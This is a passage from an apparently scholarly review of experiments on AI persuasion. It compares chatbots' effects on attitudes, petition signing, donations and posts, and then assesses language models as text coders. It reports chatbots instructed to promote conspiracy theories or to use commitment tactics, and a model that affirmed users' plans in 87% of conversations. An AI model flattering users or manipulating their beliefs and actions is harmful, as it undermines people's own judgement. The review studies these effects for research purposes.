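A high I² does not mean that the differences between strategies were large, because I² is a proportion and contains no information about absolute size. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) warn in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* that people often misread it as a measure of size. About 1,000 people received each strategy, so the standard error of each signing rate was probably around 1.5 percentage points. On that assumption, the true effects had a standard deviation of only about 2.2 points (1.5 × √(22.4/7 − 1)). The average effect on signing was several times larger than the differences between strategies,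 so almost any of the eight would have worked quite well for a campaign.

The 0.69 can also serve as the reliability of the signing effects. If the attitude effects were equally reliable, the ceiling on the correlation would be √(0.69 × 0.69) = 0.69, and correcting for noise would raise the March estimate from 0.18 to 0.26. The same correction would widen the March interval, which runs from −0.60 to 0.79, to between −0.87 and a value above 1, so the March experiment alone can't rule out a perfect correlation.

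Adding conditions would help more than adding people. The researchers already had 200 prompts in September, but each went to only about 11 people on average. An estimate of one prompt's signing rate from 11 people would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points, which is too large to detect differences of two or three points. A better design would test perhaps 100 quite different prompts on several hundred people each. Some of those prompts would argue for the cause without asking for a signature.

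The assumption that a ranking by attitudes will also serve as a ranking by actions depends on a strong correlation between the two. Two large experiments looked for such a correlation and did not find it, which undermines the assumption.

### Donations and professional canvassers

In their study of expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion on opinions and on money in separate experiments. The opinion experiment compared 19 professional canvassers arguing for British policy stances with AI models told to provide information. The canvassers had a median of about 10,000 career conversations and were given the issues a week in advance. They moved attitudes by 6.9 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved attitudes by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

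In the donation experiment, 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person talked to Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 canvassers, or a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, so they knew the cause well. However, they normally worked on doorsteps and in streets rather than by text. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, an approach that had worked for signing.

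| | Effect on policy attitudes (points out of 100) | Effect on donations (pence out of £1) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| AI | 12.8 | 21.3 |
| AI's advantage | 5.9 | 14.7 |

AI beat the canvassers on both attitudes and donations, and the canvassers beat a neutral chat on both. AI's effect was nearly twice the canvassers' on attitudes and more than three times theirs on donations. The gap between those ratios is only weak evidence that AI's advantage was larger for donations, because the experiments used different causes and AI prompts, and the canvassers' effect on donations could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p.

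The agreement is also consistent with the petition results. A persuader who writes faster and knows more may do better on every measure, even though two prompts given to the same persuader rank differently on attitudes and on signing. The donation experiment used only one AI prompt, chosen because it suited actions, so it can't show whether the prompt that changes opinions most would also have raised the most money. The researchers' decision to change the prompt suggests that they didn't expect it to.

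Compared with the canvassers, AI raised the share of people who donated by 6.0 percentage points. Among donors, the average gift was also 12.9p larger in the AI group, but this comparison is not fully randomised because that average includes the extra donors AI recruited, who may have been more or less generous than the rest.

Participants also rated how much their partner had used each of seven techniques, and AI scored higher than the canvassers on all of them. Its biggest lead was in getting people to plan how they would act (15.0 points on a 100-point scale), followed by drawing them into increasing commitments (12.6). The technique Claude was instructed to use showed the third-largest lead (10.3). Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people who felt convinced may have rated their partner higher on every technique. If so, we can't tell from the ratings what made them give.

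In September 2026 the researchers contacted all the participants again. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversations. Those who had talked to AI gave 1.4p more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser, with an interval from −2.2p to 5.0p.

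AI's lead over humans on donations may have faded at the same rate as its lead on attitudes, so these results don't show that attitudes last longer than generosity. The lead on attitudes shrank to about 27% of its original size, and 27% of the original 14.7p lead on donations would be 4.0p, which is inside the interval. Fading also matters less for actions, because Save the Children keeps the first donation even if the donor never gives again, while an opinion that disappears before anyone acts on it has no comparable lasting effect.

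### Convincing advice and unchanged donations

AI doesn't always raise donations, even when people find it very convincing. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers would carry out the winner's decision, so participants were deciding about real money, though each was unlikely to win it.

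People rated the AI's advice far more convincing than the human advice (d = 0.91) and the AI more trustworthy (d = 0.92). But they donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after no advice. None of the differences in donations was statistically significant. The interval for the AI's effect compared with no advice runs from about −£10.30 to £1.10, which is consistent with a sizeable fall in donations but not a large increase.

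Maier and colleagues told the model to discuss the decision and stay on topic, but did not ask it to persuade anyone. When advisers suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' averaged £35.90. If both advisers recommend about the same gift, people shouldn't give different amounts merely because they like one adviser better. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that ratings of an adviser can rise without any change in behaviour, but weak evidence about what a persuasive AI could do.

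Average donations could also hide influence if the AI made stingy people more generous and generous people stingier. Weight of advice is designed to detect this kind of influence, but it would work poorly here because it needs a recommendation that differs from the person's first choice, and the model tended to go along with whatever people had in mind. It affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The model's stated preference was a poor guide to the advice it gave. When the researchers asked the same model directly how it would divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity 20 times out of 20.

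### Older tests of surveys against behaviour

Researchers who study health campaigns and voting have compared what people say with what they do for much longer than AI researchers have, and some of their results give more support to attitude scales. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, examined 317 studies covering 22 choices that message designers face, such as whether to tell a story or give statistics. The advantage of one kind of message over another was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour. O'Keefe had earlier found that asking people to rate how persuasive messages are barely helps to pick the better one, so the favourable conclusion here doesn't come from a general faith in surveys.

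The petition results seem to contradict O'Keefe and Hoeken's review of 1,149 studies, but the messages compared in the review typically differed more in their effects. O'Keefe and Hoeken found that the typical gap between two kinds of message was a correlation of about 0.10 (d = 0.20), which they call small. For a petition that half of people sign, that gap would be about 10 percentage points, several times the gaps between the eight March strategies. Attitude scales may therefore be able to distinguish messages that differ by 10 points but not prompts that differ by two.

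Averages over many studies can also hide particular choices on which the measures disagree. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics had more influence than stories on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. This resembles the March result, in which facts about the issue did well on attitudes and worst on signing. However, an intention is still something people say, as is the likelihood of sharing a post that participants reported in the conspiracy experiments.

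The closest comparison with a real vote comes from Switzerland, where until 2003 some municipalities held referendums on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and cast a secret ballot. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) later asked 1,979 people from the same places to accept or reject invented applicants described by the same attributes.

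In the real referendums, applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The version of the survey that showed two applicants side by side in a table reproduced this penalty almost exactly, even though people might be expected to hide such discrimination from a survey company. Across all 21 effects the researchers compared, its estimates differed from the real figures by 2 points on average and by 9 at most.

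The same survey predicted that voters would reject 21% of the real applicants, but they had rejected 37%. A survey can therefore measure what sways people while getting the overall level of their behaviour wrong. This error matters less to persuasion researchers, who mostly want to measure the effects.

How well the survey matched real behaviour depended on details that few people would have guessed. The version closest to the real leaflets described one applicant at a time in a short paragraph, yet it showed no clear penalty for any country of origin. Nearly three-quarters of the people who saw it accepted every applicant, which suggests that many weren't reading carefully. A version given to students and university staff did worst. Möller and Petzold note in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?* that results vary widely across studies that check this kind of survey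 against actions.

Hainmueller and colleagues also asked people to make the same decision as the voters, to accept or reject an applicant. Rating support for road pricing on a slider, as Ruth did, is less like signing a petition. The equivalent question would be whether she would sign this petition, with her name and email address, if offered it now. O'Keefe's results for intentions suggest that her answer would predict signing better than her support for the scheme does. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning half of the people who receive each prompt to answer the question and the other half to receive the real petition. That way, nobody would sign just to be consistent with an earlier answer.

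## Why the measures diverge

Three sets of experiments produced the gaps that most need explaining. A one-sided writing assistant shifted people's posts more than twice as far as their survey answers. Chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories and chatbots that debunked them changed belief by similar amounts, but debunking changed what people would post far more. The prompts that most increased support for a petition did not produce the most signatures. Each explanation below fits some of these results better than others.

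### Random error and coarse scales

Random error in each measure can't fully explain why the measures disagree about the same change of opinion. Such error doesn't favour one side of an argument, so it can't explain why debunking moved posts further than promotion did when both groups used the same scales. No plausible amount of it could explain most of the writing assistant's gap either.

Noise alone looks unlikely to explain the petition results, though it is a more plausible explanation there because the correlation rests on a handful of conditions and is very uncertain. Across the 15 conditions in September, Hackenburg and colleagues found that how much participants said they had learned correlated at 0.87 with effects on support and at −0.15 with effects on signing. If support and signing reflected one underlying change, and the signing effects were as reliable as those in March (about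 0.69), learning should have correlated with signing at 0.72 or more. That is well above the 95% interval around −0.15, which runs from −0.61 to 0.39. This evidence is imperfect because the conditions shared models and prompts, and because agreeable people may report both more learning and more support, which would inflate the 0.87.

Coarse scales hide change in people who start near the top of the scale. In the petition experiments, supporters did most of the extra signing, but other people's attitudes moved most. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether this ceiling effect had produced the split and concluded that it had not.

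### Different objects

Psychologists ran into a similar problem decades ago. In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed studies that compared people's attitudes with their actions and found correlations that were rarely above 0.30. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, took a less gloomy view of the same kind of evidence. They found strong relations only where the attitude and the act concerned at least the same target and action. Their principle of compatibility, in full, is that an attitude predicts an act well only when both concern the same action, target, context and time. Ruth's slider and her petition match poorly:

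| Element | Slider | Petition |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The road-pricing scheme | A petition for the scheme |
| Action | None stated | Signing with a name and email address |
| Context | None stated | A paid survey, straight after a chat |
| Time | None stated | Now |

*The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) describes a meta-analysis of eight studies that directly compared attitudes to an object in general with attitudes to a specific act. The correlation with a single act was 0.13 for general attitudes and 0.54 for attitudes to the act itself.

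Compatibility easily explains why people found an AI adviser very convincing but gave no more to a malaria charity, because they rated the adviser, not the gift. It also fits the March petition experiment, where getting people to plan how to act (+21.2 percentage points) or to make promises (+20.6) raised signing more than facts about the issue did (+16.2). Plans and promises concern signing more directly than facts about pig farming do. *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome* (2025) applies the same idea to persuasion in general, matching belief, attitude and behaviour strategies to their own outcomes, though its chart of the pattern is hypothetical. However, the petition measures weren't badly mismatched, because participants rated their support for the petition itself, and the rating left out only the act of signing.

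The principle may also reconcile the petition results with O'Keefe's finding that attitudes and behaviour usually rank messages alike. As Conner and Norman (2025) explain in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, researchers studying behaviour change usually ask people about the behaviour itself, such as whether "my avoiding red meat" is good or bad. If most of O'Keefe's studies did this, their measures already matched, whereas most AI studies measure attitudes to policies.

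Better questions wouldn't close the gap completely. Conner and Norman put the average correlation between attitudes and later behaviour at 0.30, but at only 0.14 after accounting for past behaviour. Intentions are a closer match to behaviour because they refer to a specific act, but they still change much more than behaviour does. Across the 47 experiments in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, treatments that raised intentions by d = 0.66 raised behaviour by d = 0.36. These results also show that changing what people intend does change what they do.

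A single action is a poor sample of the behavior an attitude leads to. Ruth might refuse to give out her email address but happily attend a public meeting. Ajzen and colleagues describe a study of students facing a proposed compulsory exam. The students' attitudes correlated at 0.34 to 0.43 with each of three actions, including signing a petition against the exam, and at 0.60 with the three combined. Combining the signatures, donations and clicks from the September petition experiment would show whether support for a petition correlates more strongly with a range of actions than with signatures alone.

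### Different thresholds

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. Almost every hotel and restaurant served them. LaPiere then wrote to each one asking whether it would accept Chinese guests, and almost all the replies said no. Many psychologists took this as evidence that words and deeds have little to do with each other. In 1963 Donald Campbell pointed out that they might be perfectly consistent. Turning away a couple at the door is harder than refusing imaginary guests by letter, so a moderately prejudiced owner might refuse by letter and still serve the couple. (The person who answered the letter may also not have been the person at the door.)

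Ratings and signatures could likewise be easy and hard expressions of one disposition. Suppose 50 sceptics of road pricing start at 30 on the slider and 50 supporters start at 70, and people sign only if they reach 75. Persuader A works on the sceptics and persuader B on the supporters:

| | Sceptics | Supporters | Average | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| After persuader A | 45 | 70 | 57.5 | 0 |
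| After persuader B | 30 | 76 | 53 | 50 |

A is two and a half times as persuasive as B when measured by the slider, but has no effect when measured by the petition. The results differ even though neither measure contains any error and nobody has more than one opinion.

Whether A or B wins also depends on how hard it is to sign. If signing took one click and people signed at a score of 40, all the supporters would sign without persuasion, so B would add nobody, while A would add the 50 sceptics.

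Real thresholds are not this sharp. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, use the Rasch model, which gives each person a probability of acting:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(attitude − cost))

If ten slider points count as one unit, a supporter at 70 with a signing threshold of 75 has a 38% chance of signing, and B raises that chance to 52%. A raises each sceptic's chance from 1% to 5%. B therefore gains about seven signatures and A about two, so B still leads, but by a much smaller margin.

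Thresholds alone can't reverse a ranking. If persuader B had moved everyone at least as far as persuader A did, B would have matched or beaten A on both measures, so a reversal requires them to move different people. The split between supporters and everyone else in the petition experiments fits this pattern overall, but it isn't enough to explain why the prompts ranked differently. The prompt about the issue would also have to get a larger share of its attitude change from non-supporters than the other prompts did.

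A third persuader could lower the threshold for signing without changing anyone's attitude, for example by mentioning that the form takes ten seconds. If the threshold fell to 70, all 50 supporters would sign and the slider average would stay the same. Something like this may have happened in March, when effects on petition support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations but every strategy raised signing by at least 16 percentage points. At least one strategy therefore raised signing substantially with hardly any change in support.

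Anyone who can appeal to either a change in attitude or a change in cost can explain almost any result. Kaiser and Wilson address a related objection, that it is circular to infer an attitude from someone's acts and then use it to explain those same acts. They respond by measuring the attitude with one set of items and predicting a different set. Persuasion researchers could be equally strict about costs by estimating them from the comparison group before they look at what the persuaders did.

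Direct tests of Campbell's idea conflict. People who don't intend to exercise or attend a cancer screening rarely do it, while 26% to 57% of those who intend to do such things fail to follow through, as we would expect if saying is easier than doing. In another experiment, some participants agreed to give to a scholarship fund when the question was hypothetical but refused when the money was real. If Campbell were right, they would have had weaker attitudes than those who agreed both times, but they did not. Research on 50 environmental behaviours fits Campbell's idea better. Researchers predicted whether people would do each one from their general attitude and the difficulty of the behaviour. Ajzen and colleagues consider the question open, but say that thresholds can't account for every case.

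### Different audiences

Costello and colleagues suggest that the gap between belief and posting arises because sharing false content can damage a reputation. Participants give their slider answers to a researcher, but a post is seen by friends, colleagues and strangers, some of whom may think less of its author. The participants in this study only imagined posting, so their reputations were not at risk, but the thought of that risk may still have affected their answers.

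Campbell would call the risk to someone's reputation one more cost. But Kaiser and Wilson expect costs to be roughly the same for everyone in a society, whereas reputational costs depend on who is reading. Someone whose friends all believe the moon landing was faked risks more by posting against the theory than for it. If reputation matters a lot, no single ordering of acts from easy to hard will fit everybody.

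The posting results also have a more mundane explanation. People differ in how readily they post about anything. Participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the habitual posters may have leaned towards the theory in their first post. If so, debunking could reverse their position, but promotion had few people left to win over. Debunking cut the share who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points, so at least that share had been willing to do so before the conversation, despite any risk to their reputation. Promotion produced only a small fall in posts against the theory with Claude (5.5 points) and no clear fall with Gemini or Grok, as would be expected if few people had planned to post against it. The shares of people on each side before the conversation would help to test this explanation.

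*Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005), a meta-analysis of 797 studies, found that attitudes predicted actions less well when people felt social pressure to act or found the action difficult. But reputation doesn't explain the writing assistant results, where the public text moved further than the private answer. The topic was whether social media is good for society, which few people would be embarrassed to discuss.

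### Shared authorship

When a model supplies some of the words, a text can change while its author's opinion stays the same. If this explains the gap between the measures, the gap should lean in the direction of the model's slant and disappear when people write alone. This explanation has the most direct support, because models shifted the stance of existing posts whose authors never saw the new versions. It also explains why the effect was larger among people who wrote quickly with the one-sided assistant.

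However, this explanation applies only when the assistant supplied some of the words being measured. Participants in the conspiracy experiment wrote their own posts, and a signature contains no words from the assistant. Answers to the survey about social media also shifted, although the assistant did not fill it in.

### Writing or acting first

The act of writing may itself have changed those survey answers. According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people without a firm view infer what they think partly from what they have done. Someone who has just written five sentences in praise of social media may conclude that they like it. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people who do have a view feel uncomfortable when they argue against it, and they can relieve the discomfort by changing the view. Jakesch and colleagues discuss both possibilities, as well as the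 possibility that the suggestions contained arguments people hadn't thought of.

Self-perception theory predicts that undecided writers will move most, while dissonance theory predicts that the biggest movers will be opponents who felt free to write something else. Jakesch and colleagues point out that the assistant had more influence on people who accepted many suggestions, but those people were more likely to agree with it already. In the later experiments, attitudes also changed among writers who accepted no suggestions. This doesn't rule out either theory, since those writers may have persuaded themselves by putting the model's ideas into their own words.

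Self-perception and dissonance make the measures agree more, while the other explanations make them diverge, so the order of the questions matters. In the writing experiment, people wrote first and gave their opinions later, and their opinions moved part of the way. In the petition experiments, people rated their support before they saw the petition, so signing it could not raise their ratings. If the researchers had asked afterwards, signers might have reported more support, and the two measures would then have agreed better even though the chatbot had not persuaded anyone further.

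Small acts inside a conversation could have the same effect. Asking people when, where and how they will do something makes them more likely to achieve their goals, with an average effect of d = 0.65 across 94 samples. Ajzen and colleagues mention better memory and a sense of commitment as possible reasons. In the March experiment, the petition appeared minutes after people had made their plans, leaving little time to forget, so commitment is the better explanation there. It doesn't require any change in what people thought of the cause.

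### One belief or several

Explaining the divergence by random error or thresholds requires assuming that Ruth has one opinion of road pricing, which every measure approximates. If the cause is compatibility or audiences, she may have several opinions, such as one about the scheme, one about signing things and one about what the forum will think of her.

A single mild opinion explains Ruth's responses quite well. Rating the scheme at 55 and writing a fairly warm post take little commitment, and signing would take more. Omar's responses are harder to explain. He writes a glowing post about road pricing, puts the slider at 50 and gives £5 to a campaign against the scheme. Anyone opposed enough to give money should also be opposed enough to move the slider below 50, so these can't be easy and hard ways of expressing one opinion. He could still hold a single opinion if he made a mistake, or if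 something else influenced his responses, such as a writing assistant or a friend who runs the campaign.

Omar's responses make sense if he has several separate dispositions. He may like the thought of less traffic, want to impress the forum and resent paying the charge himself. But a list like this could be written to explain any combination of responses after the fact. Giving him the same three tasks a month later would be a fairer test, because the pattern would repeat if it came from lasting dispositions rather than random slips.

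In Zaller and Feldman's account, people assemble answers from whatever comes to mind. *Attitude Research* argues that accounts of this kind explain the same findings without assuming lasting predispositions, and deal better with how much evaluations depend on context. On this view, the pattern should return if the forum and the campaign leaflet are the same and change if they are different. A month-long retest in unchanged surroundings therefore couldn't distinguish lasting dispositions from assembled answers. Researchers would have to change the surroundings for some people.

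Kaiser's group has the best evidence for a single disposition. Kaiser, Merten and Wetzel (2018) gave 787 people five scales of environmental attitude, built from different kinds of response such as expressions of appreciation and intentions, and found that all five measured one attribute. Kaiser and Wilson's analysis of the 1984 American presidential election gives more mixed evidence. Separate attitudes to Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale fitted people's answers better than a single preference for one over the other, and the two attitudes correlated at only −0.44. Yet using both raised the share of reported votes that the researchers could correctly classify by only one percentage point, from 87% to 88%. One attitude could therefore be enough for forecasting votes, but a campaign manager would want to measure both, because praising Reagan and attacking Mondale might win over different voters.

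In an older study of religion, general attitudes to religion predicted most single acts poorly but correlated at 0.61 to 0.71 with the total of 100 religious behaviours. People seem to have a general disposition that weakly influences many acts, but each act also depends heavily on factors specific to it. This middle view fits the evidence better than either extreme. A chatbot can influence the general disposition or a single act, so facts about road pricing might slightly change everything Ruth does about the scheme, while a promise to sign might affect only whether she signs.

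### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Noise is the easiest explanation to test. Researchers could give each prompt to two random groups and offer each group a different petition for the same cause. If a prompt's effect on signing one petition predicts its effect on signing the other, but not its effect on support, then noise in the signing effects does not explain the disagreement.

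To test compatibility, some chatbots would argue for the scheme and others for signing, and participants would rate both the scheme and signing. Ratings of signing should rise and fall with the number of signatures across prompts, even where ratings of the scheme don't. To test thresholds, researchers would vary the effort of signing, asking some people for a single click and others for a full name, address and confirmation email. They would need strong sceptics and strong supporters as well as people in the middle. If persuaders that work on sceptics get more signatures than other persuaders when signing is easy and fewer when it is hard, as A does in the example, thresholds are probably the reason. A mismatch between the scheme and the petition gives no reason to expect that reversal.

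To test whether concern for reputation explains why people's posts differ from their slider answers, a study would need to keep the effort of posting constant and vary the readers. Participants could write about a divisive but harmless subject for a real forum that mostly agrees with the chatbot, one that mostly disagrees, or one where everyone is anonymous. If people are protecting their reputations, their posts should differ from their slider answers in opposite directions on the first two forums. A general reluctance to post would have the same effect on both.

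To study the writing assistant, researchers would record participants' opinions a month in advance and then compare three groups: one writing with one-sided suggestions, one reading the same suggestions at the same pace without writing, and one writing alone. A day later, everyone would write a second post without help. If the model's words caused the gap, the gap should disappear in the second post. If writing changes minds, the assisted writers' attitudes should have shifted more than the readers', and the earlier opinions would show whether those who shifted were mostly undecided or opposed. Half of each group should report their attitudes before the second post and half after it, so that researchers can tell how much of the agreement between attitudes and posts came from the order of the questions.

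## Whether language models can replace human coders

The experiments proposed for forum audiences and writing assistants would produce thousands of posts, and a coder would have to decide which side each one argues for. Jakesch and colleagues paid 500 people to do this, one sentence at a time. Three years later, Costello and colleagues used five language models. If the models make different mistakes from human coders, or more mistakes in one group than in another, some of the gap between what participants believe and what they write could come from the coding.

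### From codebook to labels

Researchers start with a codebook, which defines each label and gives rules for difficult cases. For posts about road pricing, they would have to decide whether "It might work if the buses were better" counts as favouring the scheme. Coders practise on the same few dozen posts and compare their labels, and the researchers rewrite the rules that caused disagreements. The coders then work alone, without knowing which posts came from the treatment group. At least two of them label the same random sample of posts so that the researchers can measure agreement.

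When an LLM does the coding, researchers write the codebook as a prompt. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) used prompts that assigned the model a role, described the texts, defined the topic and categories, gave the classification rules and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Researchers "train" such a coder by comparing its labels with human ones and revising the prompt.

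Raw agreement can look impressive when most posts deserve the same label, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders label 100 posts:

| | Coder 2: favours | Coder 2: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: favours | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Coder 1: does not | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

1. The coders agree on 50 + 30 = 80 posts, so observed agreement is 0.80.
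2. If their labels were unrelated, both would choose "favours" for 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 of the posts and "does not" for 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16. Chance agreement is 0.52.
3. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.58.

If each coder had instead chosen "favours" for 85 posts and they still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 0.745 and kappa only 0.22. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works with any number of coders and with scores as well as categories. Like kappa, it falls when one label is much more common than the others. In four of the tasks that Nakamura and colleagues studied, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and human coders agreed more than 85% of the time but alpha was below 0.45.

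### Validations in persuasion research

Three checks from the studies of writing and conspiracy theories had similar raw agreement but quite different kappas. The last column gives the chance agreement implied by the raw agreement and kappa.

| Coding task | Coders compared | Raw agreement | Kappa | Chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion in a sentence about social media (four labels) | Crowd workers with one another | 84.1% | 0.76 | 34% |
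| Whether a post is for or against a conspiracy theory | Five models' consensus with one researcher | 87% | 0.62 | 66% |
| Whether a chatbot tried to persuade | One automated judge with human coders | 84% | 0.66 | 53% |

The crowd workers in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment got the highest kappa mainly because they chose from four labels, which makes chance agreement less likely. The tasks in the table differ, so it is not evidence that people code better than models. The crowd workers' kappa also measures only how well they agreed with one another, and they could have shared a misreading.

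In the conspiracy study, the five models came from different developers and scored the posts from 0 to 100 without knowing which chatbot each author had talked to. Their alpha was 0.91. One of the researchers then coded 150 posts, chosen to be difficult for the models, without seeing the models' scores. The models' consensus correlated with the researcher's scores at 0.77 and differed from them by 11 points on average. In 97% of cases, the consensus and the researcher agreed on whether a post could be scored (kappa 0.92).

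A correlation of 0.77 is hard to judge because only one person coded the posts. By the attenuation formula, perfectly accurate models would correlate at 0.77 with a human coder whose scores had a reliability of 0.59 (√0.59 = 0.77). If the researcher's scores were more reliable than that, the models made errors too. A second human coder would have helped to show how reliable the researcher's scores were. The posts were also harder than average, so agreement on ordinary posts was probably better.

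Costello and colleagues used a language model to judge persuasion attempts, to check whether their chatbots had followed instructions. They reported that the model agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another.

Akbulut and colleagues used their automated judge for a harder task, finding eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, in a chatbot's messages. On clear examples labelled by academic experts, it was right 94.8% of the time. It found 93.8% of the real cues (recall), and 92.8% of the cues it reported were real (precision). They also tested it on a difficult set, mostly borderline messages that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Against laypeople's labels for this set, its accuracy was 57.3% and its precision was 69.9%.

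Experts then labelled a small number of the difficult messages. Their alpha was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with the laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge had captured a more stable, if conservative, idea of manipulation. But 0.15 is close to chance, so it is safer to conclude that neither the judge nor untrained people could reliably label borderline manipulation. The alphas are low partly because the easy messages, which produce most of the agreement, were left out.

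A second human coder can help show whether ambiguous responses explain an automated judge's errors. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, one expert labeled 320 responses and another independently labeled 100 of them. The experts agreed 77.5% of the time (kappa 0.58). Where they agreed, the study's automated judge matched their labels in 84% to 96% of cases on most questions, but in only 44.9% on a four-way question about what the chatbot did with its original claim. Because both experts had chosen the same labels for these responses, ambiguity is unlikely to explain the low match. When the researchers merged the four answers into "kept" and "dropped", the match rose to 85.2%.

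### The case for replacement

Human coding is slow and expensive at the scale these studies need. The main study in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* collected 2.9 million ratings from 10,017 readers, which few teams can afford. Costello and colleagues automatically checked 95,707 factual claims from their first three experiments, which people could hardly have done in a reasonable time. The savings are smaller for small projects. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that developing and testing prompts also takes time, and that coding by hand can still be cheaper.

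The best evidence that models can do human coders' work comes from Nakamura and colleagues, who took one concept from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts for each. Thirteen models, the three researchers and 165 crowd workers applied the same codebooks, though each crowd worker coded only 20 texts. In the seven tasks where people agreed more, the researchers' alpha with one another averaged 0.61, and all but the oldest model had alphas of 0.47 to 0.64 with them. In the other seven tasks, the researchers' alpha was 0.28 and the same models scored 0.29 to 0.44. Crowd workers agreed with the researchers less than the models did.

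The models also matched the researchers less often on texts that the researchers themselves disagreed about. In the more reliable tasks, the models matched one researcher about 89% of the time when the other two agreed on a text, but 66% of the time when those two disagreed. Much of the apparent model error may therefore come from unclear texts or rules. For one task, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, which raised the researchers' alpha from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models then reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the researchers, although two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

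However, the human coders had not trained as a team. The researchers skipped practice and discussion so that people and models would have the same information, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. They also drafted the codebooks with the help of a language model, which might have made the codebooks easier for models to apply. The results are stronger evidence for replacing crowd workers and hastily briefed assistants than for replacing well-trained coders.

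Human labels also contain plain mistakes. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 texts on which models and human coders had disagreed. The human coder was wrong in 28.6% of the supposed errors by OpenAI's o3-mini and in 41.9% of those by GPT-4o. The review covered only disagreements, so it missed any text to which the model and the human coder had given the same wrong label.

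On some tasks, neither human coders nor models are reliable enough. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found agreement on evaluative language too low to rely on either. Its human coders were not native speakers, and they labelled whole sentences without marking the words that had led them to each label, so the researchers often couldn't tell what a label was based on. Costello and colleagues avoided that problem by requiring each model to support its score with a quotation.

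Unlike human coders, a model doesn't get tired or drift from the codebook as it labels thousands of posts. But its labels may change with differences in prompt wording that people would ignore. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes measuring how stable a model's labels are across prompts with the same meaning, and taking the majority label from several such prompts.

### Why agreement among models is not validity

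If five models each label 85% of posts correctly and their mistakes are independent, the majority label will be right about 97% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 85% of the time, even though the models agree perfectly. An alpha of 0.91 could therefore come from accurate models or from models that share errors. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) notes that errors can be correlated across developers too, so using models from five developers helps less than we might hope.

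Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025), in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, found signs that language models share errors. They gave four models, with five prompts each, 2,459 replies to YouTube news videos that people had coded as rational or not in an earlier study. Most of the 20 combinations of model and prompt matched about 85% of the human labels. If their disagreements with the human labels had been independent, at least 13 of the 20 would have matched the human label on nearly every reply. That happened on only about 80% of replies, and on many of the rest, most of the combinations disagreed with the human label.

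These shared departures from the human labels changed the result. With human labels, replies to satirical videos were no more or less rational than replies to other news videos. With model labels, every combination produced a positive correlation between satire and rationality, and most of these correlations differed significantly from the human result. For rationality, combinations with higher F1 scores, which balance precision and recall, tended to be further from the human result, so choosing the combination with the best score would not have helped.

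The twenty language models are not necessarily wrong where their labels differ from those of the human coders. Random mistakes by the human coders could have hidden a small real difference, and Nakamura and colleagues would probably suspect that "rational" was poorly defined. Stolwijk and colleagues reply that noise in the human labels can't explain why the models with better F1 scores were more biased. Their models are also old by now, the newest being from 2024. Still, testing another model would not settle whether the models or the humans were right, which would take a better codebook and more careful human coders.

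### What coding errors do to an effect

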